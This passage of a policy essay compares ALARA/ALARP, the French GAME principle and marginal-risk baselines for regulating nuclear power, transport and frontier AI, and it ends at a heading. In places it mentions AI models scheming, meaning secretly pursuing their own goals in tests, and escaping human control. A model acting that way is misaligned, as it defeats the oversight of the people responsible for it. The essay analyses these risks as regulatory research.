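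Joslin and colleagues also dispute the NRC's claim that ALARA depends on LNT, which the agency gives as a reason for dropping ALARA. ALARA needs some estimate of how dose relates to harm, but that estimate could come from another model. If small doses were harmless, the $200,000 filter would have no benefit and ALARA wouldn't require it. They want regulators to consider several plausible models at once. For example, a regulator who thought LNT and a model with a safe dose were equally likely might halve the filter's estimated benefit to $36,500. With a factor of 10, the plant would still have to install it.

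They want the same treatment for the safeguards. Operators often assume that a protective measure works as designed, but people make mistakes and equipment performs worse in practice. If the filter stopped only half as much radiation as expected, its benefit would halve.

Part of their argument is specific to American law. A 2024 act requires the NRC to regulate efficiently while still protecting the public, and a Supreme Court decision the same year ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Joslin and colleagues expect courts to take "efficient" to mean that the NRC must weigh costs against benefits. But the case for writing the calculation down doesn't depend on these legal changes. An operator who has to state the cost, the dose avoided and the value of a person-rem can show when it has done enough, and an inspector who wants more has to say which figure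 is wrong.

### Could an AI developer do the calculation?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, propose using ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") in safety cases for frontier AI. They think existing AI safety cases focus too much on whether a finished model is safe to release. In aerospace, engineers make an engine safe through decisions throughout its design, and testing confirms the result. For AI, this might mean changing the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons. ALARP gives developers a reason to consider such safeguards early, because a safeguard that is reasonably practicable before training may be far too expensive afterwards.

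Their discussion of ALARP is short and contains no calculation. Under ALARP, the "risk owner", whoever is responsible for the risk, may deploy a system once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. To see whether a developer could show this, we can try to estimate each term of the formula.

The developer can estimate the direct cost of a safeguard fairly well, since it knows what it pays for staff and computing. The cost of delay is harder to estimate. If lost sales count, postponing a product that earns $10 million a day by two weeks costs $140 million, even if the extra tests are cheap. Developers of the most profitable models would then have the strongest excuse for skipping those tests. A safeguard may also block legitimate uses, such as a biologist's harmless questions. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators used company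 revenues to estimate the benefits of an activity, and warn that doing the same for AI could miss many of the gains to society, such as scientific advances.

The reduction in risk is much harder to estimate. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on training models to reason about safety rules before they act. They say this cut the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. But these figures measure how often models misbehaved in tests. To estimate expected harm from them, the developer would also need to know how often real users put the model in similar situations, how often its scheming would succeed, and how much damage would follow. The risk falls tenfold only if the remaining cases are no more dangerous than the ones the training removed and the model behaves the same way outside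 the tests.

Expert opinion doesn't yet provide a number for how much a safeguard reduces risk. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked experts how far they agreed that various measures would effectively reduce particular risks. Their answers can help a developer decide which safeguards to try first, but a rating such as "strongly agree" can't be multiplied by the value of a life to calculate a safeguard's benefit.

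If the developer did have a probability, the calculation would be easy for some harms. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and a safeguard would remove half of that risk. The safeguard would prevent 0.05 expected deaths a year, worth $630,000 at the NRC's value. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to $6.3 million a year on it. If the risk estimate were ten times too low, that limit should have been $63 million.

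The formula fails for the worst harms. Feakins and colleagues say the severity of an existential catastrophe "would appear to be infinite", and suggest that ALARP eases the problem. ALARP can't do this on its own, because if severity is infinite, any reduction in probability has infinite value and no safeguard is ever disproportionate.

Putting a finite value on extinction helps only a little, because the spending it justifies depends on differences in risk that nobody can detect. Eight billion deaths at $12.6 million each come to about $100 quadrillion, without counting future generations. If a safeguard may cost up to 10 times its expected benefit, one that cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion would justify spending $1 billion, while one that cut it by one in a trillion would justify $1 million.

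Someone still has to choose the disproportion factor. In the mining case, the owner did its own calculation, but a court could find it wrong. Feakins and colleagues say regulators, users and developers should all help decide how much residual risk to tolerate. In practice, the risk owner for a frontier model is usually the company that wants to sell it, which would have a strong incentive to choose a low factor.

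ALARP is more useful for AI if the developer starts with the cost of a safeguard and works out how much harm it must prevent. If the cost can be up to 10 times the benefit, a filter that costs $50,000 a year is worth adding if it prevents at least $5,000 of expected harm a year. That is the same as cutting the annual chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by 1 in 2.5 million. A developer could reasonably conclude that a filter does at least that much without knowing the exact figure. ALARP therefore covers risks that are cheap to avoid but that a fixed limit would not require the developer to reduce.

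This approach works less well for expensive measures. A delay that costs $500 million would have to cut the yearly chance of the same attack by about 1 in 250, and experts could disagree by several orders of magnitude about whether it would. Under the rule in *Edwards*, the owner has to prove that the cost is grossly disproportionate. A developer that can't estimate a safeguard's benefit can't prove this, so it might have to adopt almost any safeguard a regulator suggested.

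## The case against an open-ended duty to reduce risk

A duty to take every reasonable safeguard has no obvious end, because people can keep disagreeing about what is reasonable. Critics of ALARA think nuclear regulators have come to treat a safeguard as reasonable if the plant can afford it, which makes the duty expensive. The engineer Jack Devanney, who helped design the ThorCon reactor, says nuclear power is doomed unless governments abolish the duty.

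### How costs could rise to match a rival's

Under a cost-benefit test, a regulator asks whether a safeguard's benefits justify its cost. Devanney says that under ALARA the regulator asks only whether the plant could pay for the safeguard and still compete with other sources of electricity. If it could, the safeguard is "manifestly" achievable, and a regulator who doesn't require it is failing at the job.

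Suppose nuclear power costs 4 cents per kilowatt-hour before these requirements, and coal power costs 6. The regulator can add requirements costing 2 cents before the plant starts to lose customers. If an engineer then finds a way to generate nuclear power for 3 cents, the regulator can add 3 cents of requirements. Electricity costs 6 cents either way, so whoever invested in the better design gains nothing. The same holds for any design that costs less than its cheapest rival, because the regulator can add requirements until the two cost the same.

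| Invented case (cents per kilowatt-hour) | Nuclear cost before requirements | Coal cost | Cost of requirements | Final nuclear cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 4 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Cheaper design | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Coal becomes dearer | 3 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Coal becomes cheaper again | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The last row also assumes that regulators add requirements when the industry can afford them but don't remove them when it no longer can. Devanney thinks this pattern, known as the regulatory ratchet, explains what happened in the United States. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, proposed the duty in 1971, and it became formal policy in 1975. Fossil fuel prices soared in the 1970s, and he says the cost of nuclear power rose in step with them. When coal became cheaper after 1980, the requirements stayed and utilities stopped ordering plants.

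This history fits the theory but doesn't test it very well. Nuclear and coal costs could have risen together for other reasons, and the price movements don't show that regulators considered coal prices.

Devanney's evidence on running costs has a similar weakness. Three Spanish reactors normally employed 850 people but ran with 120 during the Covid-19 pandemic, and he takes this to mean that paperwork requirements had inflated the staff. But a plant that can postpone maintenance, training and inspections for a few months still has to do them eventually.

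The NRC now agrees with part of the argument. In its July 2026 proposal to drop ALARA, it says that operators and regulators have often applied the duty "without a reasonable stopping point". They came to expect operators to use any available way of reducing the dose, however small the reduction. This supports the claim that the duty had no effective limit, but not the stronger claim that costs rise until they match a competitor's. A regulator could insist on many wasteful measures and still leave a nuclear plant much cheaper, or much more expensive, than coal.

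### The British filters

Devanney's most detailed example is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design already operating in Japan. Its developers applied for British approval in 2013, hoping to build two at Wylfa in Wales. According to Devanney, Japan had required high-efficiency air filters only on the building that handled radioactive waste. The British regulator wanted them on every ventilation outlet, including the turbine building's, which meant redesigning most of the ventilation system.

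The developers calculated that the filters would cut the yearly dose to the most exposed member of the public from 2.2 microsieverts to 2.1. The difference is about the dose from eating a banana. Devanney says the regulator accepted the calculation but still insisted on the filters.

In American units, the filters would reduce the most exposed person's dose by 0.01 millirem a year. On the linear model, that lowers their risk of dying of cancer by about 6 in a billion for each year of exposure. At the NRC's value of $7,300 per person-rem, the reduction in dose is worth about 7 cents a year. Even if 100,000 people all benefited as much as the most exposed person, which is very unlikely, the filters would be worth about $440,000 over 60 years. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developers would have to spend up to $4.4 million.

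Devanney doesn't say what the redesign cost, but it could easily have been more than that. If so, the British test of gross disproportion should have excused the developers. The whole dose from the vents also carried a risk of only about 1 in 8 million a year, well below the 1 in a million that British nuclear regulators regard as broadly acceptable. So if his account is accurate and complete, the regulator required more than its own principles did. But the dose figures seem to describe normal operation, and a regulator might want filters mainly for when something goes wrong.

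He says the regulator wouldn't yield because other reactor designs had already met the requirement, so it was plainly achievable, and their makers could have complained of favouritism if a competitor had been exempted. On his account, costs rise because one company's compliance sets the minimum for the next, even if nobody compares the plant with coal.

The filters didn't stop the project. The regulator eventually approved the design, and the developers withdrew in 2020, citing financial reasons, after the government refused them the subsidy they wanted. Devanney would replace such requirements with a fixed limit on the most exposed person's cancer risk, perhaps 10 in a million, and let the designer decide how to meet it.

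### Why a regulator might keep tightening

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, attributes the ratchet to how blame is assigned. People blame the regulator who approved a reactor if it has an accident, but when strict requirements prevent a reactor from being built, few people notice and no official loses a job. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and prevents $1 million of expected harm. An official who waives it saves society a net $99 million but receives none of the money, and may face an inquiry if an accident follows.

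Devanney repeats a story that illustrates this. At a government laboratory in Idaho, a forklift dripped water from a fuel storage pool along a road. The people who ordered the cleanup weren't spending their own money, and they had the whole half-mile path dug up and the debris sent away for expensive burial. The contractor then repaved the road with local stone that was naturally more radioactive than the material removed.

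Crawford gives a good reason to expect pressure in one direction, but doesn't show how strong it is. Courts, legislators and the industry itself may push the other way. The result probably depends a lot on whom the regulator answers to, as South Korea illustrates. Defenders of ALARA often cite Korea and China as countries that have the duty and still build reactors. Devanney replies that Korea's president controls the nuclear regulator, so a company with a complaint can get the president to intervene. He says the regulator's behaviour changed sharply when an anti-nuclear president took office in 2017 and again when a pro-nuclear one followed in 2022.

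In this reply, he concedes that the duty needn't have the effect he describes if someone with authority wants reactors built. He adds that nobody knows what Korean reactors would cost without ALARA. That is true, but it makes his theory hard to test, because even cheap reactors wouldn't be evidence against it.

Another objection came from a reader of Crawford's newsletter, Roots of Progress: if American regulation were the main obstacle, companies could have built cheap reactors in Mexico and sold the power across the border. Another comment quotes a possible answer from Gordon MacKerron, who wrote about nuclear costs in 1992. MacKerron argued that once the country that developed a technology tightens its standards, other countries find it difficult to defend lower ones. This might explain why strict rules spread, but it implies that they result partly from public opinion, which would remain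 if ALARA were repealed.

### The American repeal

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the order's two complaints were that they "lack sound scientific basis" and that they make plants protect people from doses below natural levels. The second complaint is weaker than it sounds, because if the linear model is right, natural radiation causes some cancers too, and what matters is how much it costs to avoid the extra dose.

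Idaho National Laboratory recommended ending the ALARA requirement in a July 2025 review. By January 2026, the Energy Department, which oversees the laboratory, had dropped ALARA from its own rules. Zhang notes that it did so without a public rulemaking. The department's rules cover its own reactors and those its contractors run, while the NRC regulates commercial reactors and most civilian uses of radioactive material, including those in hospitals.

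The NRC published its own proposal in July 2026. It would keep a linear model and the main dose limits but replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which operators must do more as doses approach the limit. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, describes how this would work for the public:

- Below 25 millirem a year, the operator would not have to reduce the dose further.
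- Between 25 and 100 millirem, it could use a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a reduction was worthwhile.
- Doses above 100 millirem would remain forbidden, although the NRC could approve higher limits case by case.

Operators would have to train workers at doses above 0.1 rem a year and monitor individual doses above 0.5 rem. Some workers could exceed the yearly limit if their total dose over several years stayed low enough.

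The proposal ends the duty at a clear point, but a rather permissive one. On the linear model, an annual dose of 25 millirem carries an annual risk of about 1 in 70,000. That is roughly 15 times the level British nuclear regulators regard as broadly acceptable, so a British operator would still have to look for reasonable ways to reduce it.

The NRC considered keeping ALARA and clarifying what "reasonable" meant, but decided this wouldn't solve the problem for long. Some evidence supports that view. In 2021, when the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon the linear model, it explained that ALARA required reasonable efforts, not the lowest possible dose. Five years later, it says that explanation was correct but practice is still too strict. *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* (McDermott, 2026) reports that Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear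 energy, had expected a clarification but is open to being convinced that the new approach would work as well.

The NRC doesn't seem to have finalised the radiation rule by late November 2026. The rule could take effect in early 2027 if the NRC adopts it, according to ASNT, a society for specialists in non-destructive testing. In October the NRC finalised a different rule, which lets companies use test data from government demonstration reactors in licence applications. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), that was the first major change to reactor rules completed under Trump's order.

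### Would doses rise?

The main worry about repeal is that doses will drift up towards the limits. The NRC thinks they won't. Existing plants wouldn't have to change anything, and high-radiation areas are expensive to work in because operators must restrict access and do more surveys. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told McDermott that companies would keep reducing doses.

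That incentive protects workers more than neighbours. Under the current ALARA objective, plants try to keep the public's dose from radioactive wastewater to 3 millirem a year, and the proposal would require action only at 25. The NRC would also raise its standard for airborne emissions from 10 millirem to 25, calculated for a hypothetical person living at the edge of the site. Actual doses would be lower, because people live further away. But Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, told Pappas that he wasn't sure public doses would stay low without pressure from the regulator.

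For workers, ALARA has also made up for a high limit. The ICRP recommends an average of no more than 2 rem a year, while the American limit is 5. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, points out that actual doses have been well below 5 rem with ALARA in place. The NRC decided against lowering the limit partly for that reason. Removing ALARA would weaken that justification, and Higley thinks the United States may then need to adopt the international figure.

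Experts still disagree about the effects of low radiation doses, and therefore about how much a higher dose would matter. In E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026), Steven Biegalski, a nuclear engineer at Georgia Tech, says there is no evidence of harm from doses at the limits. Pappas cites large studies of nuclear workers that suggest low doses increase cancer risk. David Richardson, a radiation epidemiologist, estimates that a career at 5 rem a year would raise a worker's lifetime cancer risk by 20 percentage points.

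Part of this disagreement is about whether to consider one year's exposure or a whole career's. A single dose of 5 rem is below the range where data from atomic bomb survivors give clear evidence. But 40 years at 5 rem a year adds up to 200 rem, far above the start of that range. The body may cope better with a dose spread over decades, but a career at the limit might still do harm even if one year at the limit does no detectable harm.

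Not everything that reduces radiation exposure makes workers safer, though. Higley gives the example of someone who wears full protective clothing and a respirator to enter a slightly contaminated area. The equipment slows the worker down and may cause heat stress, which could be more dangerous than the radiation.

The NRC estimates that its proposal would save the industry $9.53 million a year. At $7,300 per person-rem, an increase of about 1,300 person-rem a year would cancel that saving. This could mean an extra 1 rem for each of 1,300 workers, or an extra 22 millirem for each of about 60,000 neighbours. The NRC expects other benefits that it couldn't quantify, but by its own figures the repeal is worthwhile only if doses stay nearly as low as they are now.

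The small saving is also a problem for Devanney's claim that ALARA made nuclear power uncompetitive. A new plant can cost more than $30 billion, so if he were right, removing ALARA should save far more. He could reply that decades of requirements are already built into the designs and into other rules, and that the estimate leaves out reactors nobody has tried to build. But in that case, repealing ALARA wouldn't undo most of the damage.

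Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks the NRC should improve ALARA instead, since it already allows operators to weigh costs. He thinks it became a political target because people mistook it for a duty to minimise doses whatever the cost. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2025 that AI companies' demand for electricity is driving the push to weaken nuclear regulation. The NRC mentions global competition in AI as one reason to act urgently. This may explain why the change came in 2026, but the petitions the NRC rejected in 2021 dated from 2015, long before the current demand for data centres. The political motive is a reason to examine the NRC's reasoning closely, but it doesn't make that reasoning wrong.

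### Nuclear power as a warning for AI

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen draws the comparison in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He calls the suppression of civilian nuclear power perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime, blames the precautionary principle for it, and says that slowing AI will cost lives. Devanney's narrower argument is more useful than this general complaint about caution because it identifies particular features of a rule that could cause trouble.

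An open-ended duty to reduce risk could turn voluntary safeguards into requirements. Suppose an AI developer starts paying outside experts to spend a month attacking each new model before release. A regulator might conclude that a month of testing is reasonable and require it of everyone. If another company then added a second month, the requirement could grow again, even if the extra month had found nothing. Companies that foresaw this would have a reason not to try new safeguards. The largest developers might like the requirement, since smaller rivals would struggle to pay for it. Devanney says something similar happened in nuclear power, where established companies embraced a system that protected them from cheaper competitors.

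A duty like ALARP could be especially prone to this in AI. In the British filter case, the developers could at least calculate the dose and argue that the benefit was trivial. An AI developer often couldn't estimate the benefit of a test or a filter well enough to make that argument.

The comparison is weaker on who makes the decision. Crawford's argument assumes a regulator who can refuse permission and who suffers if something goes wrong. For frontier AI, the developer mostly makes the decision, and its incentives favour releasing too early because other people would bear much of the harm. A government agency with the power to block models could develop the opposite bias, but the European Commission has only recently gained some of that power.

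AI risk is also uncertain in a different way from radiation risk. Critics of ALARA object to spending large sums on risks that are very small even on the linear model, and much of the scientific argument is about whether low doses do a little harm or none. For AI, people disagree about whether a model could help cause a disaster that kills thousands. A safeguard whose benefit nobody can measure might be worthless, like avoiding a banana's worth of radiation, or it might prevent such a disaster.

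Devanney's price mechanism doesn't transfer easily to AI either. Electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from coal, so the price of coal power sets a fairly clear limit on what customers will pay for nuclear power. AI models differ in quality, and customers may pay much more for a better one. AI safeguards are also easier to reverse. A rule change during construction can force a reactor's builders to tear out finished work, while an AI developer can often quickly remove a filter that proves useless. Delays are harder to undo, because a rival may have taken the customers in the meantime.

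AI regulators would find the NRC's solution difficult to copy. The NRC can tell an operator to stop reducing doses at 25 millirem because operators can measure or calculate doses, and because decades of research connect doses to cancer, however imperfectly. An AI regulator could set a level of risk below which a developer doesn't have to do anything more, but it would first need a way to tell whether a model was below that level.

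## The case for judging a new technology against what already exists

Regulators can avoid estimating a technology's total risk by comparing it with something people already use. On this view, they should allow a new system if it is no more dangerous than the old one. Nobody has to decide how many deaths are acceptable, because people already live with the old system's record. A new system that is just as safe leaves them no worse off, provided it replaces the old one.

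### How French regulators apply the rule

European transport engineers call this principle GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". French law has a version called GAME, "globally at least equivalent". A 2017 decree requires anyone who builds or modifies a metro, tram or similar system to make it at least as safe overall as existing systems that provide a comparable service. STRMTG, the state body that oversees the safety of these systems, explains how to prove this in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022). Builders can follow recognised technical standards, compare their system with one already running, or analyse the risk of each possible accident.

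A builder who chooses the comparison must use a reference system that has run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that exposed a safety defect. The reference system must also do the same job in similar conditions, so builders compare metros with metros and trams with trams. If good practice has improved since engineers designed the reference system, the builder has to close each gap or justify it. The required level of safety therefore tends to rise. This prevents builders from using a poor old system to justify a poor new one, but it could also contribute to the regulatory ratchet that Devanney describes.

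"Globally" means that a builder can make up for a weakness in one part of the design with extra protection elsewhere. But the builder can't offset a higher risk of derailments, collisions or fires with a lower risk of hitting pedestrians. A new tram that would kill two fewer pedestrians a year but add one expected death a year from derailments would fail, even though it would save a life a year on balance.

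STRMTG also refuses to count the lives a new line would save by drawing people out of their cars. If builders could count those lives, they could justify a much less safe metro, and the regulator thinks standards would inevitably fall. GAMAB, as France applies it, is therefore stricter than a rule that allows anything safer than what people use now, because a new metro has to be as safe as other metros even if it is already far safer than driving.

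The choice of baseline matters for driverless vehicles. Under STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), the reference for a driverless transport service should normally be another driverless service with two years of good results. If no suitable reference exists, the operator must analyse the risks in detail, and it gets no credit for replacing ordinary road traffic. Germany's rules seem to set a different standard. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that they imply a vehicle should be statistically as good as a human driver. A related test, positive risk balance, requires fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver, according to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025). A driverless car that is twice as safe as a human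 driver but half as safe as an established driverless service would pass this test and could fail the French one.

### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

In AI, the same kind of comparison is usually called marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. A developer may not know how often its model's advice would lead to a successful attack, but it can test whether volunteers get further with the model than without it.

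Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, recommend comparing an AI system with the existing process it would replace when nobody knows the right answers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which evaluators score bids for a contract. Across 200 synthetic cases, a human working with an AI system was inconsistent less often than two humans, by 0.2%, and the paper concludes that the new process is no worse. So small a gap is weak support for that conclusion. Consistent scores can also be wrong, because two evaluators with the same bias will agree with each other.

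Williams and colleagues identify four baselines: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Human performance suits an AI system that takes over a person's job, but it is less useful for misuse, since a model can be worse than an expert and still help a novice. The choice of baseline can greatly change the answer, as these invented figures show.

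| Invented case: what is available | Yearly chance of a successful attack | Increase by the time the new model is out |
|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 10 in 100,000 | 11 in 100,000 |
| Models from 2023 | 12 in 100,000 | 9 in 100,000 |
| Also the developer's previous model | 18 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Also a rival's latest model | 20 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Also the new model | 21 in 100,000 | – |

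A developer that chose the last baseline could report an increase one-eleventh the size of the one it would report against a world without AI. Both figures would be correct, because the smaller one counts only this release's share of the total change from AI.

Alaga and Chen (2025) describe two baselines for measuring marginal risk in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline might include only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers didn't consistently say which baseline they were using. They worry that if developers shift towards post-AI baselines, every model could look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

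Koessler and colleagues advise stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Open models

Marginal risk is especially important in the debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Ziosi and colleagues describe a framework, proposed in 2024 by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, for comparing the risk of open models with that of closed models and of sources that don't involve AI. A model that gives instructions for making a weapon adds little risk if a web search turns up the same instructions.

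Researchers have since used the concept more widely. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) divides a cyberattack into seven steps and examines what AI adds to each, then does the same for defence.

The Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI have built marginal risk into a policy for open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers compare each release with existing tools and proprietary models. A release that exceeds the best proprietary models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matches them would get standard tests, and one well below them would get lighter checks.

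One problem is that closed models keep improving, so a model that needed an outside audit one year could need only light checks two years later, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. An open model can also be more dangerous than an equally capable closed one, because the developer of a closed model can monitor users and block them. The framework partly deals with both problems. It sets red lines that no release may cross, whatever other models can do, and it treats open models as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed ones. It also calls for developers to test what a skilled attacker could get out of a model after removing its safeguards.

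### When the baseline is a rival's model

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frontier safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. Anthropic said in its May 2025 policy, which it changed in 2026, that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set more conditions for lowering safeguards. The company would have to rigorously confirm the rival's position, announce the change, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

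Meta's February 2025 framework went furthest in one respect, because a model reached its critical threshold only if a given disaster would not happen without "this particular model". On a literal reading, two companies could release equally dangerous models and neither model would reach the threshold, because either model could cause the disaster without the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied this definition.

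There is a reasonable argument for these clauses. If criminals can already get a dangerous capability from one company, an expensive safeguard at another may do little to reduce the risk and only lose that company customers. But this assumes that the criminals know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the last assumption is unlikely to hold.

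The argument mostly fails for accidents. If a model gives dangerous health advice, a second model that does the same will harm more people, because more people will receive such advice. Likewise, if each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

A company also has to know how capable its rival's model is and how good the rival's safeguards are. Developers struggle to judge this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having established whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. A company under commercial pressure could easily overestimate a rival's capabilities or underestimate the rival's safeguards.

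Even an accurate comparison can make each developer's contribution to risk look small. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* compares AI companies to laboratories that excuse their own poor biosecurity by pointing to other people's. In the discussion below it, one participant argues that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Another replies with an example in which three developers each pose an independent 80% risk. The total risk is 99.2%, but it would still be 96% without any one of them, so each could truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

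Courts have faced a similar problem with asbestos. Suppose a miner works at five mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner could say the miner would have become ill anyway, but Williams and colleagues note that some legal systems would hold all five liable.

Aviation regulators would hardly let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. But European rules may leave some room for this argument in AI. The EU's Code of Practice seems to let companies consider open models when deciding how well to protect their own models from theft, but it is less clear whether they may do so for other safeguards.

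### How small increases add up

Suppose a developer may release a model if it adds no more than 10% to the previous model's risk. The first release could raise the risk to 1.1 times its original level and the second to 1.21 times. Even if every release passed this test, the risk could be about 2.6 times its original level after ten releases and nearly 11 times after 25. If the original risk was 1 in 10,000 a year, 25 releases could raise it to about 1 in 900. A company that released a model every two months could reach that level in about four years.

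Raman and colleagues make this objection in general terms, warning that using existing models as the baseline could produce exponential growth in risk. Even a rule that forbids any increase could allow the same result if tests can't detect a difference of less than 10%. New models may also come with better safeguards, so the risk might not rise this fast, or at all, but the rule wouldn't prevent such a rise.

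| Rule (original risk = 1) | Highest permitted risk after 10 releases | After 20 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% more than the previous model | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| Each release may add 10% of the original risk | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Up to 10% more than in a fixed baseline year | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Up to 10% more than the previous model, but never above 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A fixed baseline year stops the drift for a single developer. But ten developers each allowed to add 10% could still double the risk between them. The baseline also becomes harder to use over time, since someone has to estimate how dangerous the world would now be with only the AI of, say, 2023. And a developer might have to withhold a model that would add almost nothing to what people can already download.

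A cap on total risk accounts for the number of developers, but someone has to divide the permitted risk among them. If existing models already use up the allowance, a careful newcomer might have to stay out while a more reckless company kept selling. A regulator could instead make the companies that pose the most risk reduce theirs first, which no company could force its rivals to do.

Developers could also report both marginal and absolute risk. The developer in the earlier table would report that its release adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack and brings the total to 21 in 100,000. Reporting both wouldn't prevent a bad decision, but it would make the drift visible. Alaga and Chen recommend part of this. They want developers to state their baseline and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically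 whether the cumulative trend warrants a different threshold.

### A rival is not a replacement

The comparison with existing technology is most persuasive when the new technology will displace something worse. The effect on total harm is:

**Change in harm = harm from the new technology − harm from the old technology it displaces**

Suppose an old technology kills 100 people a year and a new one would kill 40. If the new one completely replaces the old, deaths fall to 40. If people adopt the new one but use the old one as much as before, deaths rise to 140. The new technology saves lives overall only if it prevents more than 40 of the deaths the old one causes each year. A regulator should therefore ask how much of the old technology the new one will replace, as well as which is safer.

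A model that is as dangerous as its rival keeps total harm the same only if it displaces all of the rival's harm. That could happen if the people who misuse it would otherwise have misused the rival's model in the same way. A company might even reduce harm by winning customers from a less careful competitor. But when a company lowers its safeguards because a competitor's are weak, the competitor's model usually stays on the market, and the company's existing users lose protection.

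A regulator can judge some AI systems against what they replace, for example by comparing the accident rates of driverless cars and human drivers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) normally starts from the risk in a world without language models, but it notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. All of that risk is new, so a regulator would have to decide how much of it to allow without an existing danger for comparison.

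## The case for demanding proof of safety when harm could be irreversible

Losing control of a highly capable AI system is unlike any existing danger, and some researchers would accept almost no risk of it. They want developers to prove that such a system is safe before anyone builds or releases it, and they would treat serious doubt as a reason to stop.

### When the first error is final

Aviation became safe partly because investigators worked out why planes crashed and engineers changed later designs. This approach works only if society survives each error and can act on what it learned. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that it would fail for AI that could outperform people at all valuable work. If such a system took control while pursuing goals that conflict with ours, nobody could correct it afterwards, so its developers would have to get the goals right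 on the first critical try.

One reply is that developers do get practice by releasing many weaker models first. Whether that is enough depends on how well lessons from a system that can't take control apply to one that can. Growiec and Prettner doubt that training on human feedback, the usual way to correct models, will work for much more capable systems. If they are wrong, trial and error may be safer than it looks, but this would be hard to confirm before building the more capable system.

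Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks waiting for better evidence is dangerous. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he doesn't claim precision. He expects the main disputes about AI safety to stay open until it is too late to change course, and wants a pause now.

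The people at risk also haven't agreed to take that risk. Someone who boards a plane accepts a small risk for the sake of the trip, but nobody has asked most of the world's population whether they accept the risk from AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, accuses AI companies of playing "Russian roulette" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*).

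A 2025 open statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a poll in which 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

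The statement gives no figure for acceptable risk and doesn't say who would decide whether a consensus exists. If Irving is right that the main disputes will stay open, the statement's first condition might never be met, which would make the ban permanent in practice.

### The limits Russell and Tegmark propose

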